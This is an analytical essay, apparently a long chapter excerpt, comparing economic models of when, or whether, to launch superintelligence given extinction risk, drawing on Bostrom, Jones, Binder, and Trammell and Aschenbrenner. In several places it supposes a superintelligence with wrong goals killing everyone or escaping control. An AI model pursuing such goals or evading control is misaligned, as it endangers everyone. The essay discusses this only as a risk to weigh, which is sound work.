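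Let b be the yearly background risk and p the chance that a superintelligence launched today would kill everyone. Suppose safety research reduces p at a steady rate s. Waiting a short time lowers AI risk at the rate s × p. It also exposes humanity to the background risk, which matters only if the launch would have gone well, so the loss is b × (1 − p). Waiting remains worthwhile until the two are equal:

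s × p = b × (1 − p)

which gives

p = b ÷ (b + s)

Binder's example assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year and an AI risk that falls by 10% a year. In that case, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about 1%. The table below applies the same formula to Ord's background risk and to a background risk ten times as high, both starting from an AI risk of 10%.

| AI risk falls by about | Background risk of 0.09% a year | Background risk of 0.9% a year |
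|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Wait 19 years, launch at 8.3% | Launch at once |
| 10% a year | Wait 24 years, launch at 0.9% | Wait 2 years, launch at 8.3% |
| 20% a year | Wait 16 years, launch at 0.4% | Wait 4 years, launch at 4.3% |

With Ord's estimate of background risk, the model's optimal waits are long even when safety research progresses slowly. They would be much shorter if the model also counted deaths from ordinary causes. The long waits also depend on research continuing to cut the remaining risk by the same proportion for decades, which may be optimistic if researchers solve the easy problems first.

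In the model, refusing superintelligence forever is never the best choice. A constant background risk, however small, would eventually destroy humanity, so even a very dangerous launch offers better odds of survival than no launch. This conclusion assumes that only superintelligence could prevent that outcome. If treaties, vaccines or other inventions could push the background risk towards zero, humanity might survive without superintelligence.

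A government that cares mainly about its own survival would take larger risks with AI. Suppose it sees a 1% chance each year that a nuclear rival will destroy it. By the same formula, with AI risk falling by 10% a year, it would launch advanced AI once the risk fell to about 9%, while humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell to about 1%. Safety research could then backfire. If a new technique cut AI risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch immediately, and everyone would face an 8% risk that waiting could have reduced.

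### How growth could shorten a time of perils

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, examine how the pace of technological progress in general affects the chance of catastrophe. They argue that stopping progress is safe only if existing technology is safe, and that if it is not, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

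Their simplest model, from an earlier version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), assumes that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on which technologies exist. Faster growth then shortens each dangerous stage. Suppose the world must pass through three stages, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, before reaching safety. If each stage takes 20 years, the total chance of catastrophe is about 13%. At double speed, each takes 10 years and the total is about 7%.

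Doubling the speed of technological progress raises the chance of catastrophe in the first 20 years from about 2% to 6%, so acceleration would look like a mistake at first. The early risk is higher because the world reaches the dangerous middle stage sooner, but it also leaves that stage sooner. If technology stopped in the middle stage, the chance of catastrophe would be about 39% over the next century and would keep rising towards certainty.

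Going back to a safer level of technology would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would probably end in disaster.

This simple model does not explain why the future should become safe. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn to wealth. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of possible output that people consume instead of giving it up for safety. People give up consumption when they pay for pandemic monitoring, for example, or ban a profitable but dangerous product. The yearly risk is

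constant × A^α × x^β

where α measures how much technology raises the risk and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. The model requires β to be larger than α, which allows a society to become richer and safer at once. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the extra output, the risk doubles. If they give up half of their possible output for safety, they consume as much as before the doubling and the risk is half what it was. If they give up about 29%, the risk is unchanged and they still consume 41% more.

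Rich societies have more reason to make such sacrifices, because an extra holiday matters less to someone who already takes several, and a longer future becomes more valuable as life improves. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The name comes from a pattern some economists see in pollution, which rises as countries industrialise and falls once they can afford to clean up.

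### When faster growth adds to the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result for the simple model applies when every technology and safeguard speeds up together, but AI progress may be much less balanced. They give an example in which safeguards improve at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. After t years, technology has raised the yearly risk in proportion to (1 + t)^k, while safeguards have reduced it in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 + t)². Humanity has a chance of surviving forever if k is below 1, but catastrophe becomes certain if faster progress pushes k above 1.

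Diplomats and regulators work at much the same speed however good AI becomes, so this example may be closer to reality than a balanced acceleration. In *Existential risk and economic growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, one reader cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort. If so, a general speed-up could bring unsafe AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. A pause in AI alone would be very different from the stagnation in the model, because research on vaccines and AI safety could continue.

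Wealth also makes people safer only if governments act on their citizens' wish for safety. Another reader in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and a rich country may fear this as much as a poor one. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), likewise note that a lack of coordination could prevent the later fall in risk. They add that if developers lock in an AI's goals before people realise how dangerous growth has become, the AI may go on underestimating the danger.

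Some risks, called transition risks, come from inventing a technology rather than living with it. Suppose each of ten future experiments has a 1% chance of destroying the world. Running them over ten years instead of fifty leaves the total risk at about 10%, and only cancelling some of them would lower it. If hurrying makes the experiments more dangerous, because researchers take less care or cannot learn from one before starting the next, acceleration raises the total risk. Transition risk may be the largest part of the danger from superintelligence.

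Even where faster growth lowers total risk, the benefit may take a very long time to appear. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* pointed out that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and the coming peak is very high. At a yearly risk of 0.01%, about 1,400 years of stagnation would add up to as much risk as the three stages above. If no safe future exists, faster growth cannot prevent catastrophe, but it can make it happen sooner, and people would lose decades of life.

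2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the latest version of the paper, concludes that slowing progress usually raises the chance of civilisation's failure. In the passages it quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a weaker claim, that transition risk can limit the safest growth rate but that this rate stays above zero while any state risk exists. If the safest rate were 2% a year, a world growing at 4% would be safer if it slowed down. The paper does not establish whether AI is now advancing faster or slower than is safest.

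### How AI adds to the same dangers

People created nearly all the state risk that superintelligence might remove. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction in any given year is below one in 870,000. The rest of the risk comes from technology, and AI may increase some of it before superintelligence exists.

Ord's main concern about AI and pandemics is that more people will become able to cause one. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the chance that someone will try goes up as more people gain the ability. Chatbots can speed up the spread of that ability by explaining difficult science to people without much training.

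The best direct test so far is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, some with AI models and others without, and the two groups' results did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about models from mid-2025, because the trial tested whether beginners could do the practical work, which written answers about biology do not show. But a trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, newer models are considerably more capable, and a trained scientist might gain more from AI than a novice.

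AI developers' assessments of their models have become more worrying. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to cause harm, although it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber danger. Both companies restrict what the public can do with these models. A cyberattack is unlikely to cause extinction by itself, but it could disable hospitals or power grids during another crisis.

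AI's effect on nuclear risk is harder to measure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could strike back. If AI helped one country find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival might fear losing its weapons and be tempted to use them early in a crisis. AI could also shorten the time leaders have to check a warning. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. An automated system might not have. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

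Bostrom thinks any pause just before AGI should be short, partly because he fears that systems at that stage could lead to biological attacks or a major war. A longer pause would prolong people's exposure to dangers that more advanced AI might reduce.

The risk added by a pause depends on its timing. If advanced AI raised the background risk from 0.09 to 0.9 percentage points a year, a two-year pause before it spread would add about 0.18 points of risk, while the same pause afterwards would add about 1.8. Bostrom still prefers the later pause because he expects safety research to go faster then. To justify the later pause on these figures, researchers would have to reduce AI risk ten times as fast as they could during the earlier one.

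### Using AI for defence

AI can strengthen defences as well as attacks. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and fixed 43 of them. Attackers can use the same skill, so defenders gain the advantage only if they find and fix flaws first. Developers can check their code before releasing it, but many hospitals and small companies take months to install a fix.

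*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared the reasoning of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, in a podcast interview with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun expects defenders to keep up, arguing that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy replied, in effect, that people can recover from a cyberattack and learn from it, but could not do so after an existential catastrophe. The historical record LeCun cites includes only disasters that humanity survived, so it offers little reassurance about a disaster that humanity might not survive.

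Ord is most excited about pandemic defences that do little to help an attacker. One is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal an unknown virus in waste water or airport air before anyone notices symptoms. The other is cleaner indoor air, through better filters and ultraviolet light that kills germs. Both work against new viruses, require little change in behaviour and would also reduce ordinary colds and flu.

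AI could help with sequencing by picking out a new virus among millions of harmless fragments. Installing air filters depends more on money and builders than on AI. Both measures fit the defensive acceleration that Buterin favours, and governments could put them in place during a pause in AI development. Each would lower the background risk, and in Binder's model a lower background risk makes it worth waiting for a safer launch.

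## How much risk of extinction could the benefits justify?

Binder's model assumes that people can wait for a safer launch. A simpler approach is to compare launching superintelligence with never launching it. The break-even risk is then the chance of killing everyone at which the two choices are equally good. Bostrom counts only years of life, and his best-known figure is 97%. Charles Jones, the economist behind the Empty Planet model, also counts income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and some of his figures are as low as 2%.

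### Bostrom's launch-or-never model

Bostrom compares the 40 years people would have left without superintelligence with 1,400 years after a successful launch. He gets the first figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. The second figure is based on the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, 0.05% to 0.08% a year. At 0.07%, about one person in 1,400 dies each year.

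If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%

At a 97% risk of extinction, people would have a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years. They would live another 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would have without a launch.

When the gain in life expectancy is this large, its exact size barely changes the break-even risk. On a podcast from Andreessen's firm, Bostrom called a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound", according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, which noted that he offered no clinical evidence for such long lives. But even a life expectancy of 10,000 years would only raise the break-even risk from 97% to 99.6%. The risk would be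 much lower if the gain were small. If AI doubled the remaining 40 years to 80, it would be 50%, and if AI added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

Superintelligence might also make life better. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without it and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. With a constant death rate m, life expectancy is 1 ÷ m, so the general formula is

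break-even risk = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

The table gives Bostrom's results for three levels of quality.

| Remaining life expectancy after a launch | Quality unchanged | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Improving the quality of life raises the break-even risk most when AI adds few years. Sixty years that are each twice as good count as 120 ordinary years, which doubles the break-even risk. With 1,400 years to gain, nearly any risk is already below the break-even level, so better quality of life makes little difference.

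### Is a 97% risk acceptable?

The calculation behind the 97% figure shows only that a launch would raise average life expectancy on the stated assumptions. It leaves out how gains and losses fall on different people, and it gives a person's thousandth extra year the same weight as the first. Readers can easily mistake the figure for a recommendation, partly because Bostrom's own table is titled "Acceptable AI-risk". When a LessWrong reader said the model made a 97% risk acceptable, Bostrom replied that this wording could be highly misleading. In a preface to the LessWrong version, he adds that anyone choosing the best timing "all things considered" would need to weigh other important factors.

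One of those factors is future generations, which his person-affecting view leaves out. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Steven Levy of Wired pointed out to him that extinction would also mean no more births.

As in the airplane analogy, a safe launch might fail to deliver the benefits. If it has a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years of life and otherwise leaves them with their usual 40, expected life after a safe launch is 176 years, and the break-even risk is 77%. If the chance is one in a hundred, expected life is about 54 years and the break-even risk is 25%. The break-even risk can therefore be high even if AI will probably not defeat ageing, but not if the chance is very small.

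### Diminishing marginal utility

Economists use "utility" for the benefit a person gets from something, and "marginal utility" for the benefit of having a little more of it. Marginal utility usually falls as a person has more, which is why extra money matters less to the rich than to the poor.

The parameter γ (gamma) describes how fast this happens. In the usual formula, a person who already has an amount c values a little more of it in proportion to

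1 ÷ c^γ

If γ is 0, every extra unit is worth the same. If γ is 1, doubling what a person has halves the value of one more unit. Doubling cuts that value to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. Economists also call γ the risk-aversion parameter, because people who value further gains less have less reason to gamble what they already have.

Bostrom applies the idea to years of life. He observes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they died at once or doubled their remaining lifespan, although accepting and refusing give the same expected number of years. In his later models he sets γ at 0.26, a typical value in health economics research. Doubling a person's remaining lifespan then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so they would refuse the coin toss but accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death for the same gain. In the simple comparison of 40 years with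 1,400, the break-even risk falls only from 97% to about 93%.

Many people would be much more cautious than that. Suppose someone would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double their remaining years. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes about 5.13 doublings. If they were equally cautious about each one, they would accept any survival chance above 0.9^5.13, or about 58%. Their break-even risk for the whole gain is therefore about 42%.

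### How long would it be worth using a dangerous AI?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones applies diminishing marginal utility to consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services. In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of use carries a small chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever. The only decision is how many years' worth of AI to use.

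Jones compares money with lives by starting from estimates that Americans value a life at about $10 million. Economists get such figures from how much money people want in return for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, for example, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. Spread over 40 remaining years of life, $10 million is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

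Another year of AI use is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

With a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss from the first year of use is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so people should go ahead. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so they should not use the AI at all.

At a 1% risk, people should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and how soon they reach that point depends on γ.

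| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption (log utility). Each doubling of consumption then adds the same benefit, however rich people already are, so people in the model would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. When γ is 2, they would stop once consumption had risen by 57%.

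Log utility also makes the answer extremely sensitive to the size of the risk. If the risk is 1% a year, people should use the AI for 40 years. By the same formula, they should use it for about seven years at 1.5%, and not at all above about 1.7%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", and nobody could measure such a risk precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

His valuation of life is also uncertain for risks this large. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would probably not accept $3.3 million for a 1 in 3 chance.

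### Would poor people accept more risk?

Jones expects people in poor countries to tolerate more risk than people in rich ones, because extra income benefits them more. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. At $40,000 the figure falls to about 1.7%, and at $80,000 to about 0.8%. He also warns in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person.

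The formula fails for the very poor, however. Jones chose its constants to match the value of life in the United States. When γ is 2, the formula implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death. More than half of the world's people live on less than that, and most of them plainly want to go on living. His figures for γ of 2 or 3 therefore fit typical Americans much better than humanity as a whole.

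The comparison between rich and poor also assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate. If poor people's incomes grew more slowly, they would face the same risk of extinction for a smaller gain.

### A single gamble on wealth

In his more detailed model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people launch the AI. Without a launch, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. A successful launch either raises growth to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite. The second case is a version of what some writers call the singularity, when technological progress becomes so fast that normal limits no longer apply. The AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

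The table shows the break-even risk in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only about 7%, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. The utility of a year is

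7 − 1 ÷ c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average and death has a utility of zero. A year of life is worth 6 now and could never be worth more than 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, they should accept a risk of up to 1 ÷ 7, or 14%, to reach 7. But ordinary growth would also make them richer, if more slowly. Once Jones discounts later years, it would give them an average of 6.5. The gain from infinite wealth is then only 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ 7 is about 7%.

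When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit. Infinite consumption is then worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. He prefers values above 1, as many economists do, but the break-even risk changes quickly between 1 and 2. When γ is 1.5, his formula gives a break-even risk of about 10% for 10% growth, twice the figure when γ is 2.

### Why longer life matters more than wealth

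Jones describes longer life and extinction as "in the same units" because medicine adds years of life and extinction destroys them. A second century of life can be as good as the first, but more wealth adds much less to well-being once people are already rich.

In the model, the discount rate and the death rate both reduce the weight of later years. Without AI they add up to 2% a year, so a constant benefit is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 times its yearly value. If AI halves the death rate, the total falls to 1.5% and the benefit is worth about 67 times its yearly value. Someone choosing whether to develop AI should therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 50 ÷ 67, or about 25%, even if AI brings no extra wealth. This is why the break-even risk is above 25% for every value of γ once the death rate halves.

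Halving the death rate would add far less to life expectancy in reality than in Jones's model. In the model, people have the same chance of dying at 20 as at 90, so halving that chance doubles their life expectancy. Actual death rates among adults roughly double every eight years of age. If medicine halved them at every age, a 68-year-old would face about the same risk that a 60-year-old faces today, and people would gain about eight years of life. If life expectancy in the model rose from 100 to 108 instead of 200, the break-even risk for γ of 2 and 10% growth would fall from 29% to about 8.5%.

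The 29% figure therefore requires AI to slow ageing itself, not only to cure individual diseases.

### How discounting changes the answer

Jones also asks what happens if people give the distant future more weight. The table below uses his model with γ at 2 and infinite consumption. The net discount rate is the rate at which people discount future benefits, minus the birth rate. Births offset discounting because they add people who can enjoy the benefits, so the net rate can be negative. The middle row applies Jones's formula to a value he does not report.

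| Net discount rate | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

If AI brings only wealth, caring more about the future makes people more cautious. Ordinary growth would eventually make later generations nearly as well off as AI could, so AI mainly helps those who live sooner, while extinction would harm every generation.

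If AI also lengthens life, every later generation gains as well, and the break-even risk rises. The 91% figure is extreme partly because the model keeps the birth rate the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. Jones shows that a large effect remains without this assumption. If the same number of people were born each year and lived twice as long, the population would eventually double. Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% for that doubling.

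But if the planet could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would leave room for fewer births. The total number of years lived would not change, so from an impersonal view most of the gain would disappear.

Discounting has a large effect on Bostrom's result too. With a yearly discount rate r, his formula for lives of unchanged quality becomes

break-even risk = 1 − (m₁ + r) ÷ (m₀ + r)

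At a 3% discount rate, which Bostrom uses in most of his later models, the break-even risk is about 44% instead of 97%. At 1.5% it is about 61%. Most of the extra 1,360 years lie centuries away, so even a low discount rate removes much of their value. Bostrom similarly finds that, with a 3% rate and no progress in safety, people should launch at once if the risk is 20% but never if it is 50%. If life after a launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk at 3% would rise to about 72%.

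### Aaronson's "Faust parameter"

In a 2023 blog post, written while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name refers to the legend in which Faust sells his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson said his own parameter might be as high as 2%.

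The risk Aaronson would accept is close to Jones's figures for wealth when γ is 3, which range from 1.9% to 2.6%. But Aaronson was thinking of knowledge, not income or medicine, and he might accept a higher risk for a cure for ageing.

Even a 2% risk of extinction is a large gamble, since with eight billion people alive it amounts to 160 million expected deaths. To break even at that risk, the benefits must be worth about 2% as much as everything that extinction would destroy. Someone who expects humanity to have a very long future might find the risk too high for answers that people may eventually discover anyway.

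### Which assumptions matter most?

The estimates differ most because of their assumptions about whether AI would defeat ageing. If Jones's model assumed, as Bostrom does, that a launch would give people 1,400 years of life, its break-even risk for γ of 2 and 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to about 50%. Bostrom's model gives 44% with a 3% discount rate. With similar benefits and discounting in both models, the results are much closer than the two authors' best-known figures suggest.

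The 50% figure still depends on a safe launch being certain to bring such long lives. If the chance of such lives were one in ten, and AI otherwise raised only income, the break-even risk would be about 13%.

Both models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. One reader of Bostrom's post objected that AI might leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, Bostrom's original break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. The models could also overstate the harm of losing control. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of losing control than of extinction.

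Jones acknowledges two other limitations. His models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people would think extinction worse. They also leave out the option of delaying the AI until it is safer. He told SIEPR that his results are not predictions or recommendations.

Estimates of the extinction risk from AI vary widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. This exceeds every figure in Jones's table for γ of 2 or 3, so on those assumptions nobody should launch. Ord's estimate for AI was 10%, which included catastrophes other than extinction. At that level, a launch would be too dangerous if AI brought only wealth, but worthwhile if it doubled life expectancy.

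## How long is it worth waiting for AI to become safer?

Someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to launch today can wait instead of refusing it forever. A year of waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people who might have benefited from a launch will die during that year. If catastrophe means that AI kills everyone, another year is worth waiting when

fall in the catastrophe probability > share of people who die while waiting

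Suppose that a launch today carries a 20% risk and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.76%, die each year. The first year of waiting is worthwhile because it cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, which is more than 0.76. The gain shrinks as the risk falls. Once the risk reaches 6%, another year would remove only 0.6 points, so launching is better than waiting.

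This rule slightly overstates the loss from waiting, because people who die before the launch miss only a chance that it would have succeeded. At a 20% risk, the exact loss is 0.76 × 0.8, or about 0.6 percentage points. The rule also assumes that AI would have saved everyone who dies. In the middle case above, a year of delay eventually leads to 10.4 million deaths, or 0.13% of the population, so waiting is much easier to justify.

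In an online discussion, Matthew Barnett applied the same reasoning to a ten-year pause. He supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that the pause would halve it. He expected about 68 million people to die each year during the pause, or 680 million in total, which is 8.3% of the people now alive. He assumed that faster medical progress could have saved them. For someone alive today, the pause would remove a 1% chance of being killed by AI but leave an 8.3% chance of dying, mostly from ageing, before the cures arrived. Barnett concluded that this does not clearly favour a pause if only existing people count. He thought that even a two-year pause that halved the risk would not be clearly favoured. About 1.7% of people would die during it, which is more than the one percentage point of risk avoided.

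His opponent accepted that a pause isn't worthwhile if it cuts the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives are given no weight, but he expected a pause to cut the risk by notably more. They disagreed mostly about how much researchers would achieve during the pause.

Under this rule, how long to wait also depends on a person's age. Barnett noted that a typical American man of 25 has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, or roughly 0.2% a year. He would gain from waiting even if AI became safer quite slowly. An 85-year-old, whose risk of death is around 10% a year, usually would not. Bostrom adds that sick, poor and unhappy people have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait. Old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people an earlier one for their grandparents',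 but he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

### Bostrom's timing formula

Bostrom turns the rule into a formula for the best launch date. Let p₀ be the risk of a launch today, with m₀ and m₁ again the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, the continuous rate of safety progress is r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

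t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, people should launch at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, to match the life expectancies in his launch-or-never comparison.

With safety improving by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and

(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) = 0.130 ÷ 0.0243 = 5.37

For an initial risk of 20%, the natural logarithm of 0.2 × 5.37 is 0.071. Dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of about 0.7 years, or about eight months. For an initial risk of 50%, the same calculation gives 9.4 years.

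In both cases people launch once the risk has fallen to 1 ÷ 5.37, or 18.6%. The initial risk affects only how long it takes to fall to that level. Binder's model works in much the same way, but uses the yearly danger of other catastrophes instead of the ordinary death rate.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
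| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety research is useful but slow. People gain little by waiting if research barely reduces the risk, while very fast progress shortens the wait because they soon have most of the benefit.

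### What if fewer people die while waiting?

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is more than three times the actual rate of 0.76%. It gives people the right average remaining lifespan, about 40 years, but only by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying every year. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. At a constant 2.5%, about 22% of them would die within ten years, compared with about 7% at the present rate.

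A constant annual death rate of 0.76% is too low for a long wait because the people now alive will grow older. At that rate, they would have more than 130 years left on average. A better approximation starts at 0.76% and rises by about 3.7% of its value each year. People would then have about 40 years left on average, and nearly 9% of them would die within ten years, close to Barnett's 8.3%.

The table applies all three death rates to the case in which safety improves by 10% a year. Only the first row is Bostrom's, and the others are new calculations using his method.

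| Yearly death rate before launch | Deaths within ten years | Wait if initial risk is 20% | Wait if initial risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | 22% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 0.76%, constant | 7% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.76%, rising 3.7% a year | 9% | 8 years | 15 years |

With realistic death rates, the best wait in the 20% case grows from eight months to about eight years, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 8%. Bostrom considers the death rate doubling or falling to 0.07%, but as changes that might happen around the time AGI arrives, not as corrections to his starting figure.

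His general conclusion partly holds. People should still launch at once if the initial risk is low, and few of the waits last more than 20 years. But his finding that delays should usually be short depends heavily on the death rate he chose. He warns readers not to fixate on his specific numbers.

### Discounting and the quality of life

In Bostrom's basic model, discounting the future makes it worth waiting longer, because it reduces the value of the distant years people would gain but not their risk of dying when AI is launched.

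The effect reverses if life after the launch would also be much better, because impatient people then want the better life to start soon. The next table shows how Bostrom's answers change as he adds each assumption to the ones before it, with safety again improving by 10% a year and the death rate constant at 2.5%.

| Assumption | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
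| 3% yearly discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, people facing a 50% risk should launch at once if they don't discount, but wait 29 years if they do. A realistic death rate adds more to the wait than a 3% discount rate does. In the 20% case, the wait grows from 2.6 years to about ten when mortality rises as described above.

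A better life after the launch shortens the wait only up to a point. If that life were infinitely good, people would care only about their chance of reaching it, and waiting can still improve that chance. Under Bostrom's formula, with a 3% discount rate and safety improving by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 34%, however good the future might be.

### Why Bostrom would pause late

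The estimates so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom expects progress to be much faster just after developers build AGI, before they deploy it widely. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will work on stronger ones. Once they have AGI, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with safety research.

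He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then roughly at its old pace for several years. After that, it is very slow. The best pause after AGI arrives is therefore often a few months or a few years.

For example, suppose developers have just built AGI, and deploying it today would carry a 20% risk. Six months of work halves the risk to 10%, and another year brings it to 7%. After that, each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first 18 months cut the risk by 13 points, and at Bostrom's death rate, about 4% of people die in that time. A further year would cut the risk by only 0.7 points while another 2.5% of people die, so the pause should end after 18 months.

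An extra year of research before AGI would lower the final risk by only 0.7 points, the same as that further year. It would cut the starting risk from 20% to 18%, but later work would remove about two-thirds of the risk in either case, leaving 6.3% instead of 7%. This reasoning is behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds that if people can choose both the speed of AI development and the length of the pause, the best launch date is often earlier than it would be with neither acceleration nor a pause.

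The second half of the slogan is easier to defend than the first. With the actual death rate of 0.76%, the 18-month pause looks even better, because only about 1% of people die during it. But a gain of 0.7 percentage points from an extra year of early research would roughly offset the deaths during that year, so there is little reason to hurry towards AGI. Early research would be worth even more if it produced the methods that made the later windfall possible.

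### Letting tests decide

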